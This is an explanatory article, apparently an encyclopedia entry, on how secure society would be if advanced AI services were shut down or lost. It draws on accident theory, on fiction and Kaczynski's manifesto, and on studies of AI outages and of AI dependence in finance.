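# Would human civilisation be secure if advanced AI systems were shut down or lost?

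## What does it mean for advanced AI to be shut down or lost?

Advanced AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the best available, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the services and agents that companies build on them. An agent is a model that uses other software to carry out a task with many steps. People use these systems to write programs, search documents, answer customers and plan work. The term excludes older machine learning that does one narrow job, such as a bank's fraud filter. Much of it could keep working if advanced AI were shut down.

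Losing advanced AI can mean anything from a nuisance to a catastrophe. When a chatbot is down for an hour, most of its users wait or do the job by hand. A society that relied on AI to run its power grid, hospitals and food supply, and no longer had people able to do the work, could not wait long for the systems to be restored. Short interruptions have already happened, but a society that dependent on AI has so far existed only in fiction, models and forecasts.

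People risk both losing an AI system they need and being unable to stop a dangerous one. Dependence makes both risks worse, because switching a system off would also cause whatever harm would follow from losing it.

### From the model to the user

An AI model is stored as a set of files containing its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. Specialised chips load the parameters and do the arithmetic needed to answer each request. The chips are housed in a data centre, which needs cooling and a lot of electricity. A network carries requests and answers between the data centre and the user, who sees only an application, such as a chat window or a hospital's record system. The company that runs the model and sells access to it is called the provider.

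Each layer of an AI system can fail. Someone can delete or corrupt the parameter files. Chips break, and an embargo can cut off replacements. A fire or a cooling fault can close a data centre, and a long blackout stops it once the generators run out of fuel. A severed cable can make a working model unreachable, as can a bad update or a broken login page in the application.

These failures look similar to users, but repair times differ greatly. Engineers can often reverse a faulty update within hours, whereas replacing a large data centre and its chips could take years. Parameters are easy to copy, unlike chips and power stations, so a model with copies in several places is hard to lose for good. Copying can also make a model impossible to withdraw. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and nobody can recall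 it if it proves dangerous.

### Five dimensions of a loss

Shutdowns and losses differ in which systems stop, who loses them, for how long, with how much warning, and whether anyone can restore them. The table gives typical values on these dimensions for four kinds of event, though real cases will vary.

| | Outage | Shutdown | Loss of access | Physical destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | A service stops unplanned, and its provider expects to repair it | A provider, user or government stops a system on purpose | The system still runs, but some users cannot reach it | War, fire or another disaster wrecks the hardware |
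| Who loses it | The provider's customers | Everyone, or only the user who switches it off | One firm, one group or one country | Everyone who relied on that hardware |
| How long | Minutes to days | As long as the decision stands | Until the ban, dispute or broken link ends | Months to years |
| Warning | Usually none | Months for a planned retirement, none in an emergency | Anything from a notice period to none | Little or none |
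| Restoration | Repair | Possible while parameters and hardware survive | Possible without rebuilding the AI system | Only after rebuilding or moving elsewhere |

The dimensions of a loss, such as its scope and the notice given, interact. A firm that loses one AI provider can switch to a rival if the rival has enough spare chips to serve the new customers. If all advanced AI stops at once, the firm has no rival to switch to. With a year's notice, a hospital can retrain its staff, but it has no time to do so if the loss happens overnight.

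"Secure" also needs a definition, since almost any loss of AI would cost somebody money. A society is secure against a given loss if its people can still meet their basic needs, including water, food, warmth and medical care, if it can still hold off threats such as epidemics, crime and armed or digital attack, and if it can rebuild lost functions with the people, knowledge and tools that remain.

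A society can pass one test and fail another. A city with full warehouses may eat well for a month but be unable to rebuild its delivery system if nobody knows how to organise deliveries without the software. A country could feed everyone and still be vulnerable to attack. A society could also go through a deep recession and pass all three tests.

### Dependence, and how failures spread

A function can use AI heavily without depending on it. Its dependence is how far it would fall below an acceptable level if AI were gone, given the substitutes at hand. Suppose an ambulance dispatch centre must handle 100 calls an hour. It handles 150 with an AI system, but its staff alone can manage only 90. Its dependence is the shortfall of 10 calls, not the 60 by which AI raises its output. A few reserve dispatchers could eliminate the shortfall without reducing the centre's use of AI. Deskilling, the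 decline of people's ability to do a task unaided, would increase it.

A fallback is a tested way to keep a function going without the AI system that normally does it, such as paper charts that a hospital's nurses have practised using. A buffer is the stock or slack time that a service can draw on before people come to harm, such as the water in a town's tower. Harm begins when repairing the normal system and starting the fallback both take longer than the buffer lasts. If the tower holds 24 hours of supply and the crew needs 30 hours to get the pumps going by hand, the town has no water for six hours, unless someone repairs the normal controls sooner.

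In a common-mode failure, several services fail together because they share a component or a weakness. For example, two pharmacies that buy ordering software from rival firms could both lose it if both programs rely on the same AI model and that model fails. In a cascading failure, one service fails and causes others that rely on it to fail, as when a blackout stops the water pumps and leaves a hospital without water. Several AI services went down at the same time on 3 September 2026, but the timing alone does not show that they failed for the same reason.

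How far a failure spreads depends largely on what the sociologist Charles Perrow called tight coupling, which means there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (*Normal Accidents*, quoted in *When Accidents Are Normal*). In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, Perrow (1999) named complexity and tight coupling as the two properties that make a major accident almost inevitable in some settings.

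In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, Perrow gives the practical signs of a tightly coupled process: nobody can delay or reorder the steps, and only one method reaches the goal. A dam is tightly coupled because one failing component brings down others before anyone can isolate it. A university is loosely coupled because if a teacher is absent, someone can find another. Loosely coupled systems also tend to contain buffers and substitutes by luck, whereas a tightly coupled system has only those its designers built in. An office that drafts letters with a chatbot will probably manage without it, but if an AI system controlled a chemical process second by second, the operators would have only the fallbacks that somebody had built beforehand.

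The other property is complexity, which allows failures to combine in ways no designer foresaw. Perrow developed the theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where four failures coincided. Operators could have handled any of them separately, and three had occurred before. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, such an accident is "normal" in the sense that nobody can rule it out, even if it is rare. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that extra safeguards add complexity and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. An automatic switch from a failed AI model to a spare one would raise the same concern.

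Perrow's theory of system accidents covers less than its reputation suggests. He classed Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical disaster and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as avoidable mistakes, not system accidents. He also stressed how many things must go wrong together before an accident becomes a catastrophe. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as bad as Bhopal, but each time the other conditions for a disaster on that scale were missing. A competing school, High Reliability Theory, relies on training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level of an organisation to prevent accidents. Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system and found High Reliability Theory inadequate.

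None of this evidence comes from AI systems. *Can software learn from nuclear power?*, a blog essay, provides the closest link. It compares a 1970s nuclear plant meltdown to a 2011 cloud-computing outage because both involve buffers, shared subsystems and incomplete monitoring. The analogy is a good reason to look for tight coupling in AI services, but the extent of that coupling still has to be measured.

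### Where the question comes from

The worry is much older than computers. Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) built on "Darwin among the Machines", an article he had published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. According to one passage of the novel, humanity would die out in six weeks if people lost every machine at once, even knives and clothing, along with all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanics. The conclusion follows easily because Butler's scenario leaves people no substitutes, no time to adapt and no knowledge with which to rebuild. The people of Erewhon survive a milder loss, in which they destroy the machines their society had invented over the previous 271 years but keep the older ones.

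*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) describes how a society might voluntarily give up its substitutes for a technology it depends on. In the story, people live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light, music and conversation. They think visits to the surface are pointless, so the authorities abolish the respirators needed to go there, and hardly anyone objects. The engineers who understood the whole Machine have died. They left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion of them.

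The breakdown begins with small faults. The music develops a sighing noise, the bath water stinks, and people complain for a while and then stop noticing. When the beds fail to appear, the committee in charge of repairs admits that the repair equipment needs repair. The authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to study the workings of the central power station, which is in France. Finally, the communication system fails worldwide in an instant, and then the lighting and air supply fail too.

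The people in Forster's story had years to adapt, but they only got used to the Machine's defects. The door of each room is a fallback that works, because it turns on a simple hinge with no connection to the power station. But it opens onto a tunnel full of dying people who have no respirators. The only survivors are outcasts on the surface, who were already living without the Machine when it stopped. In Perrow's terms, the story combines tight coupling with a common-mode failure, because one system does everything, including its own maintenance.

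The best-known statement of the problem comes from Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. As *The Unabomber's Ethics* recounts, he sent a 35,000-word manifesto to two newspapers in 1995 and threatened more killings unless it was published. In the text printed by The Washington Post (1995), Kaczynski supposed that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, without ever choosing to hand over power and without the machines seizing it. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for humans to make, and "turning them off would amount to suicide".

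The argument assumes that no substitute exists at any level of complexity. But people who cannot run a complex system may still manage a simpler one that produces less. Kaczynski himself wrote that local craftsmen could not build a refrigerator without modern industry, but could build an icehouse or preserve food by drying it. The simpler system would still have to keep enough people alive, and he thought this depended on how quickly industry broke down. In his view, a sudden breakdown would kill many people because the world could not feed its population without advanced technology, while a gradual one might let the population fall through fewer births, though still with much suffering.

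Kaczynski's view of rebuilding bears on the third test of security. In The Washington Post text he separated small-scale technology, which a village can sustain unaided, from technology that depends on large organisations. After the fall of Rome, village craftsmen could still make water wheels, but the aqueducts fell into disrepair and nobody rebuilt them. He expected that modern technology, once lost for a generation, would take centuries to recover, because people need tools to make the tools that make other tools. Advanced AI depends on large organisations, since no village could make its chips. But he was describing the collapse of all industry, much as Butler and Forster described the loss of nearly every machine. If only advanced AI disappeared, tractors, pumps, libraries and ordinary computers would remain, along with most of the means of rebuilding.

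In *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society*, Fulano objected that people already depend on machines, so Kaczynski was advocating the suicide he warned of. The manifesto's reply is that the bigger the system grows, the more disastrous its breakdown will be, so an early collapse does less damage than a late one. This does not justify causing a collapse, and it ignores the possibility of building fallbacks while the system still works. But it does suggest checking whether shutting machines down does more harm as people hand over more of the work to them.

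*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought the passage to a wide audience in the magazine *Wired*. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy called the actions of the passage's author, Kaczynski, murderous but still saw "some merit in the reasoning". He raised such ideas with the computer designer Danny Hillis. Responding to Kurzweil's prediction that humans would merge with robots, Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He may be right about the arrival of machines, but his answer is much less reassuring about their loss, which can come in a day after decades of gradual adoption and leave people with only the substitutes they have kept.

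## What has happened when AI services stopped?

People have lost AI services many times since 2023, usually for minutes or hours, but once for four weeks across a whole country. The causes include a privacy ruling, an export-control order and faulty network settings. In each case below, users still had some substitute, and the harm researchers and journalists recorded was lost or delayed work. None reported that anyone had gone without food, water or medical care.

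### Italy's ChatGPT ban, 2023

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI switched off access in Italy, but ChatGPT kept running elsewhere. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after answering the authority's concerns.

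Italians could get round the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes lines of code.

The ban was useful to economists because it came suddenly and applied to only one country. Three studies compare programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. Their data come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub records the time of every public action. All three studies use a method called difference-in-differences. If activity rose by 2% in Italy during the ban and by 5% in France over the same days, the estimated effect of the ban is minus three percentage points. This estimate is valid only if activity in the two countries would have changed by the same percentage without the ban.

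Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the earliest result, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, within three weeks of the ban. They found that the output of Italian developers fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. They counted only releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download, and only users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. The drop was small in absolute terms, since 2.4% of these users published a release on an average day and the ban cut that share by about 1.2 percentage points.

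Broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and users without a listed organisation showed none on any measure. Only one of the eight comparisons for those two days was statistically significant. Eight independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time. That figure is only a rough guide because these eight overlap, but the drop may well have been noise. If it was real, the likely reason, according to Kreitmeir and Raschky, was that developers spent the time finding ways round the ban. Google searches for VPNs jumped in Italy, and so did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

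A year later the same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, except that Italian users closed fewer issues, which are the bug reports and requests attached to a project. On an average day 1.4% of users closed an issue, and the ban lowered that share by about 0.45 percentage points.

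Less experienced users did better after losing access to ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without it, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's errors had been slowing beginners down. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may also simply have been a distraction.

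Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tracked 88,022 users for 16 weeks: eight before the ban, four during it and four after. They matched each Italian user with similar users abroad for comparison. During the ban, Italian users' contributions fell by 6.4%. The fall came from novices, whose contributions dropped by 15.2%, while more experienced users showed no significant change. Users also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, though the evidence for this is weaker.

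| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, first paper | Kreitmeir and Raschky, later paper | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| GitHub users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Period | Two working days before and after, then three more | Four working days before and after | 16 weeks |
| Main measure | Whether a user published a release that day | Whether a user produced anything that day | Number of contributions in a week |
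| Overall result | Down about 50% for two days, then recovery | No significant change, except fewer issues closed | Down 6.4% during the ban |
| Experience | Fall mainly among accounts opened before 2016 | Accounts opened from 2017 on did better | Newest quarter of accounts did worse |

Bonabi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because four working days may be too few to catch effects on projects that take weeks. But their own week-by-week figures are evidence against this. They found a 7.9% fall in the first week of the ban, which covers almost the same days as the later paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky, so the length of the study does not explain why the two teams' results differ for that week. They found no significant fall in the second and third weeks, and a fall of 7.4% in the fourth that was only marginally significant.

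Different measures explain some of the disagreement between the studies. A programmer who goes from ten contributions a day to nine has produced less, but still counts as active if the measure is only whether they did anything. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried counting contributions and report broadly the same results. The two teams also define beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky put about half their sample in the less experienced group, while Bonabi and colleagues call only the newest quarter of accounts novices. The very newest users may have needed ChatGPT while those with a few years' practice did better without it, but neither study tests this.

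Researchers also disagree about which substitutes were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that programmers in Italy could still use Claude and Google's Bard. Bonabi and colleagues write that Bard arrived in Europe only in July 2023 and Claude only in May 2024. Those dates make it less likely that a rival chatbot hid the effect of the ban. Copilot might also have hidden it, so Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it did not. The falls were similar in both groups, which suggests that few people switched to Copilot.

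The plausible effect on the whole group therefore ranges from no change to a fall of 6 or 7%, and the effect on beginners is disputed. All three studies cover public projects on GitHub, many of them voluntary, so they give no direct evidence about offices, schools or hospitals. They also measure dependence on Copilot when it was a few months old. It could not yet hold a conversation, and no company had built its daily work around agents.

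### Two models withdrawn, June 2026

Another government order, a US export-control order, led Anthropic to withdraw two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026. This time the loss was worldwide, and customers did not get the models back until 1 July.

The order concerned foreign nationals, but American customers lost the models too. A user's connection shows their rough location but not their citizenship. OpenAI could therefore obey the Italian authority by blocking connections from Italy. Blocking by country would not exclude foreign nationals who live and work in the United States, often in the same firms and on the same company accounts as Americans. Unless a provider has already checked its users' passports, the only sure way to exclude foreign nationals overnight is to exclude everyone.

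Customers still had Anthropic's older models, so for nineteen days they lost only the improvement from one generation of models to the next. A firm did not depend on Fable 5, however heavily it used it, if an older Claude model could do the same work acceptably. The firms at risk were those that had already started using the newest models for tasks older ones could not do.

The case is more interesting for its scope than its harm. A rule aimed at one group of users cut all users off from a system, even though the models still worked. Keeping copies of the parameters in several data centres would not have prevented this. A later section discusses governments' powers to order such a stop.

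### Three providers in one morning, September 2026

On 3 September 2026, three of the best-known AI services failed within hours of each other: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Grok from SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). The table combines the companies' records and statements as reported by Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and others. Times are Pacific.

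| | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6.26 am | 9.16 am | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About 6.30 am | About 10.07 am | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 7.43 am | Routing fix at 8.17 am; incident closed at 9.55 am | A routing error |

The reports differ slightly on exact times. ChatGPT's outage is the hardest to time because OpenAI fixed the routing error after about half an hour and then recorded a second spell of errors. The end time comes from Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status record.

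Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' timelines and found that all three services had trouble at the same time for 93 minutes. That equals the time from the start of OpenAI's routing error to Claude's recovery, so the true overlap was shorter if ChatGPT worked normally between its two spells of errors. During the overlap, OpenAI and Anthropic reported higher error rates, so some requests still got through.

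The most likely link is between Claude and Grok, which failed within minutes of each other. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reported that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre. SpaceXAI apologised to other companies that use its computing centre but did not name them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). If Anthropic was one of them, two rival services went down because they shared a building, which would be a common-mode failure. The timing and the rental deal suggest this, but Anthropic mentioned only an infrastructure issue and did not confirm the connection.

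ChatGPT's problems that morning are harder to explain. Some users of the social network X guessed that people locked out of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT by rushing to it. The timing fits, since ChatGPT's problems began more than an hour after the others'. Such a cascading failure would be worrying because it could spread between companies that share no equipment.

But OpenAI blamed a routing error, and such an error can overload a service without any extra users. On 14 July, a change to OpenAI's routing settings sent web traffic to only part of its available capacity, and many users could not load ChatGPT or sign in for about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). Signs of overload on 3 September would therefore not prove that there was a rush of users. OpenAI's traffic figures for that hour might show whether there was one, but without such evidence it remains a conjecture.

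Much of the infrastructure that supports AI services kept working. ITPro found that the three largest cloud companies, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, had reported no downtime. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said its services were running normally. It is unclear whether Google's chatbot, Gemini, had an outage. Users complained of failures, but according to CircleID's *ChatGPT Claude and Grok suffer overlapping service outages*, Google acknowledged no incident and its cloud service history listed none for that day.

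The failure spread to at least one other company. Cursor, a coding tool, uses models from several providers but was still disrupted, which it blamed on the trouble at Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Its customers could still write code by hand. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that downtime can lead to lost revenue and delayed decisions, but no report put a figure on the losses from 3 September.

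Two other OpenAI outages show how repairs and safeguards can prolong a failure. On 23 July 2026, network maintenance went wrong at a company that supplies OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI (2026) reported that service was recovering after three and a half hours when the supplier's automatic defences against malicious traffic set off a second wave of disruption. The incident lasted nearly seven hours and fits Perrow's warning about added safeguards well. In another outage, OpenAI reversed a faulty settings update and restored service, but a separate, undetected bug in its deployment system then caused a second period of errors. Both outages still ended within hours because nothing had been physically destroyed.

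### How often services fail

Ookla, the company behind the outage-tracking site Downdetector, counted 6 days of major disruption to AI services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51, more than half of all days, in the first quarter of 2026.

Downdetector relies on complaints from users, and a service that gains users will draw more complaints from the same fault. Its figures therefore don't show that AI services had become eight times less reliable. People also blame the wrong company. On 3 September complaints about Gemini rose although Google acknowledged no general failure, perhaps because some users had an unrelated fault or had heard that AI was down.

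Outage trackers can differ widely on the same event. Downdetector collected more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT that day, its highest total for the service in over a year. Pulsetic recorded a peak of 11 user reports an hour for the same incident and classed it as minor. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) classed the Claude incident as major, with a peak of 185 reports an hour. User reports are a good sign that something has gone wrong, but a poor measure of how many people lost service or for how long.

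*The AI Incident and Disruption Archive (AIDA)* (Wu, 2026) relies mainly on companies' own incident records. It merges 8,189 raw reports on 30 providers of AI, cloud and developer services between January 2025 and October 2026 into 5,868 distinct incidents. Seventeen of the providers make their own general-purpose models, and their services for developers had 709 disruptions that lasted between one hour and a day. These lasted just over three and a half hours on average.

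At any given moment in the period, there was about a 14% chance that at least one of the seventeen was having such a disruption. A customer of a single provider would have seen far fewer disruptions. Very long failures were rare. Wu set aside 18 Anthropic and OpenAI incidents that lasted more than a day, and these affected administrative and compliance functions, not the models people use for their work.

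Wu found that 95% of the companies' status reports gave no root cause. Among the rest, the most common cause was a fault at a cloud supplier (27%), followed by changes to software or settings (20%) and too little capacity (19%). The companies that explain their failures may not be typical, but if these proportions hold more widely, over a quarter of disruptions start outside the AI company, in equipment that its rivals may also use.

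### How much work stops

Wu also used the archive to measure how outages affect the work of traders who run automated programs, or bots, on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Some of the bots look for price gaps between exchanges, and others exploit pending trades or loans whose collateral has fallen too low. Ethereum's public ledger records both the release of a new trading program and every trade the program then makes, so a researcher can see whether an AI outage stops people from building software, stops existing software from running, or does neither.

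AI outages seem to interrupt the development of new programs. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of traders releasing a new program fell by a third (ratio to the usual level 0.67, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.92). The ratio was 0.82 the next day and 0.66 the day after. It rose to 1.23 three days after the outage, apparently as traders finished interrupted work.

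The figures are estimates from Wu's statistical model for an eight-hour outage, not a simple average over outages of that length. The model assumes that each extra hour of outage cuts releases by the same proportion, which works out at about 5%. The recovery is less certain than the drop, since the interval for day three includes the possibility of no rebound. If the estimates are accurate, the rebound made up for about a quarter of the releases lost over the previous three days, and the four-day total was about 15% below normal.

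Bots already in operation kept trading. During outage hours, the volume of trades that exploit price gaps was 99% of normal. Wu's explanation is that the bots do not consult language models as they trade, because they have to decide within milliseconds and a call to a model in the cloud takes several seconds. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral did fall during outages, but Wu could not find the cause.

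The evidence that AI outages caused the drop in new programs is indirect, because the blockchain does not record who uses which AI tool. But the same traders kept releasing other kinds of program at nearly the usual rate, and a general internet fault would probably have slowed those releases too. Accounting for simultaneous cloud outages did not change the result.

In a smaller study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to stop using them for four working days. Six were students, and the others included a DJ and a junior software developer. The participants made at least five diary entries a day and gave interviews afterwards.

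The participants worked more slowly than they had expected. They had trouble choosing search terms for Google, and some were reluctant to ask colleagues for help in case they seemed lazy. One adjusted her schedule or worked overtime. Several lowered their standards. One student, who usually had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor, decided they did not need to be perfect. Others put tasks off until the study ended. But participants also understood their work better and felt more strongly that it was their own.

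With only ten volunteers, the study cannot show how common any of this is. It may also understate the difficulty, because participants could avoid weeks when they most needed AI, whereas people cannot choose when an outage happens. One student said she would not have taken part with a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and doubted that she could.

### From hours to months

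There is fairly good evidence about losses of AI services lasting a few hours, but little about losses lasting a few weeks. Extrapolating from it to months or years raises several problems, some of which could lead us to overestimate the harm and others to underestimate it.

Waiting is often the sensible response to a short outage. A programmer who expects Claude back by lunchtime may lose little by doing something else, and several people in the diary study knew that they only had to manage without AI for four days. Postponed work counts as a loss during the outage and as a recovery once the service returns. If the loss were permanent, people would have to do that work without AI or give it up.

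The harm from an outage is not proportional to its length, because buffers absorb short interruptions. Suppose an office can fall five days behind before it misses a deadline that matters. It could get through a hundred one-day outages without serious harm if it had time to catch up after each, but a single hundred-day outage would leave it unable to meet its deadlines from the sixth day. A long record of harmless short outages is therefore weak evidence about a loss that outlasts the buffer.

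But short losses can also overstate the damage. In the first days, some of the disruption comes from looking for another tool, and people who expect the service to return have little reason to learn another way of working. If they knew it was gone for good, they might hire staff, simplify the task or relearn an old skill. In Italy, the estimated fall in contributions nearly vanished by the third week and then returned in the fourth, so even the longest case does not clearly show whether people were adapting.

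When only some services are lost, people can fall back on those that remain. During the Italian ban, programmers could reach ChatGPT through a VPN because it was still running abroad. In June 2026 customers still had older models, and in September most of the cloud stayed up. The volunteers in South Korea felt at a disadvantage because everyone around them still had AI. In a total loss that disadvantage would disappear because nobody would have AI, but every substitute that was itself an AI system would disappear too. Averaging the effects of partial losses would not capture both changes.

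Four days of data also cannot show what happens to software that nobody maintains. Wu's trading bots kept working through the outages because people had finished building them beforehand. He notes that traders must keep rewriting their programs as the exchanges change, so a bot that works through a short outage could be useless after a year without updates. The same would apply to any service that AI builds and updates but does not run from minute to minute. A service that calls a model at every step, as some agents do, would stop at once.

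The largest gap in the evidence is that the best of it comes from programmers, traders and students, who can usually put a task off for a day. Their ability to cope is weak evidence of how an emergency ward that uses the model would manage, and an outage that halts their work may not affect a water plant that doesn't use it. The harm from an eight-hour failure depends on which services rely on the system and how long each can wait.

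## Which essential services depend on AI today?

Essential services use a lot of AI, but few seem to depend on the advanced kind yet. UK financial firms mostly use AI agents to advise staff, and the equipment that keeps electricity and water flowing runs mainly on conventional software. Hidden dependence is harder to rule out, because a firm may not know which of its suppliers use AI. Losing AI could also harm people who never use it, by disrupting the power grid and the financial markets.

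### How many firms use AI

At the end of July 2026, 22% of US firms used AI in some business function, up from 18% in December 2025, according to the Census Bureau. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 69% of firms, from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026.

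Both figures could be right. Published estimates differ more than tenfold, partly because researchers ask different questions of different kinds of firm. Estimates also depend on whether a survey counts firms or workers, because larger firms are more likely to use AI. In February 2024 the Census survey put adoption at 5% of firms, or 9% when firms were weighted by number of workers. Neither measure is a good guide to dependence, because a florist who writes adverts with a chatbot and an insurer that could not settle claims without one both count as users.

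Over 90% of the executives said AI had not changed the number of people their firm employed over the past three years, and 89% said it had not changed sales per employee. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. If a firm has as many staff as before and they produce about as much, most of the people who did the work without AI probably still work there.

That reasoning is more reliable for a whole economy than for a single office, because a claims department could come to depend on AI without much effect on the insurer's total sales or headcount. The survey also predates most of the models released in 2026. Another survey, of nearly 750 corporate executives, did find productivity gains, the largest in finance and high-skill services (*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*).

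Higher productivity makes a firm dependent on AI only if the firm then cuts staff or takes on work it could not do without AI. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% on average over three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. If these cuts were spread evenly, firms would keep nearly all the staff who could take over from AI, but if they were concentrated in a few departments, those departments could be left with too few people to do so.

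### Banking and payments

Finance has some of the best evidence, because regulators have repeatedly asked firms what AI they use and who supplies it. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Most of the AI those firms used was older machine learning. The most common type, at 32% of uses, was gradient boosting, which combines many simple decision trees to make a prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay.

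Two years later the regulators surveyed 196 firms. More than half of the systems the firms reported were generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The 2026 figures in the table come from *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Newer AI as a share of all uses | 17% (foundation models) | 56% (generative AI) |
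| Share of uses supplied by outside firms | 33% | 39% |
| Share of the three largest cloud providers | 73% | 79% |
| Share of the three largest model providers | 44% | 54% |

The trend is less certain than it appears in the table. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the mix of firms and the questions changed between the surveys, and that most of the detailed 2026 results come from the 105 firms that answered in full. The provider shares show how often firms named each supplier, not how much work runs on it.

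In 2026, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but mostly to recommend actions that a person then decided on and carried out. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% were using or planning to use agents to make trades, start payments or approve decisions about customers. If the agents stopped, the staff who now approve their recommendations would also have to do the work of preparing them.

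Older machine learning systems can do more without human approval. In the 2024 survey, 55% of all AI uses involved some automated decision-making, although only 2% were fully autonomous. For example, a card company's fraud filter may have to block a payment before anyone can review it. If the filter failed, the company could use fixed rules instead, such as a lower spending limit, and accept more fraud and more wrongly refused payments.

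Ordinary programs process payments by checking balances and updating accounts. Firms that run financial market infrastructure, the shared systems behind payments and trading, were the least likely to use AI in 2024, at 57%. Losing advanced AI today would therefore probably disrupt customer service, compliance and software work well before it stopped people from paying for food.

International evidence is similar but less detailed. The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) concluded that financial firms seemed to make limited use of generative AI in critical functions. But only a few of the authorities that answered the Board's survey asked firms how critical their AI applications were. The conclusion is therefore an informed impression,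 and it predates the rapid spread of AI agents in 2026.

### A few suppliers behind many banks

Even modest dependence on AI could be dangerous if many banks rely on the same few suppliers, because they would all lose the same function at once. According to the FSB, developing a leading model in-house is so expensive, and the staff so scarce, that banks must often use an outside model or go without generative AI. In 2026, outside firms supplied 53% of the AI systems that UK firms rated as highly material to their business, compared with 39% of all AI systems.

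The supply of AI is more concentrated than the number of model companies suggests. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) divides the supply chain into chips, cloud computing, training data, models and applications, and finds that specialised chips are the most concentrated. Banks that buy models from rival companies may still depend on the same cloud provider, and its failure would affect them all at once. A chip shortage would affect them more slowly, since chips already installed would keep working.

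A bank can reduce its reliance on any one provider by running an open-weight model on its own computers. It can also sign up with several providers, but the FSB warns that using too many can make a firm's systems too complex to manage well.

Many UK firms described their cloud suppliers as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them. Without a test, a firm doesn't know whether its data would transfer, whether another supplier would have capacity, or how long the move would take. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FCA told firms to stress-test their AI systems, keep fallback options and understand any reliance on a single model.

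The UK has also begun to oversee the suppliers directly. On 10 July 2026 it designated Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle as critical third parties, according to the technology trade body techUK. A committee of MPs had criticised the government for being slow to use its powers and asked for major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year. The first four are all cloud providers rather than companies that mainly develop AI models.

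### Electricity and water

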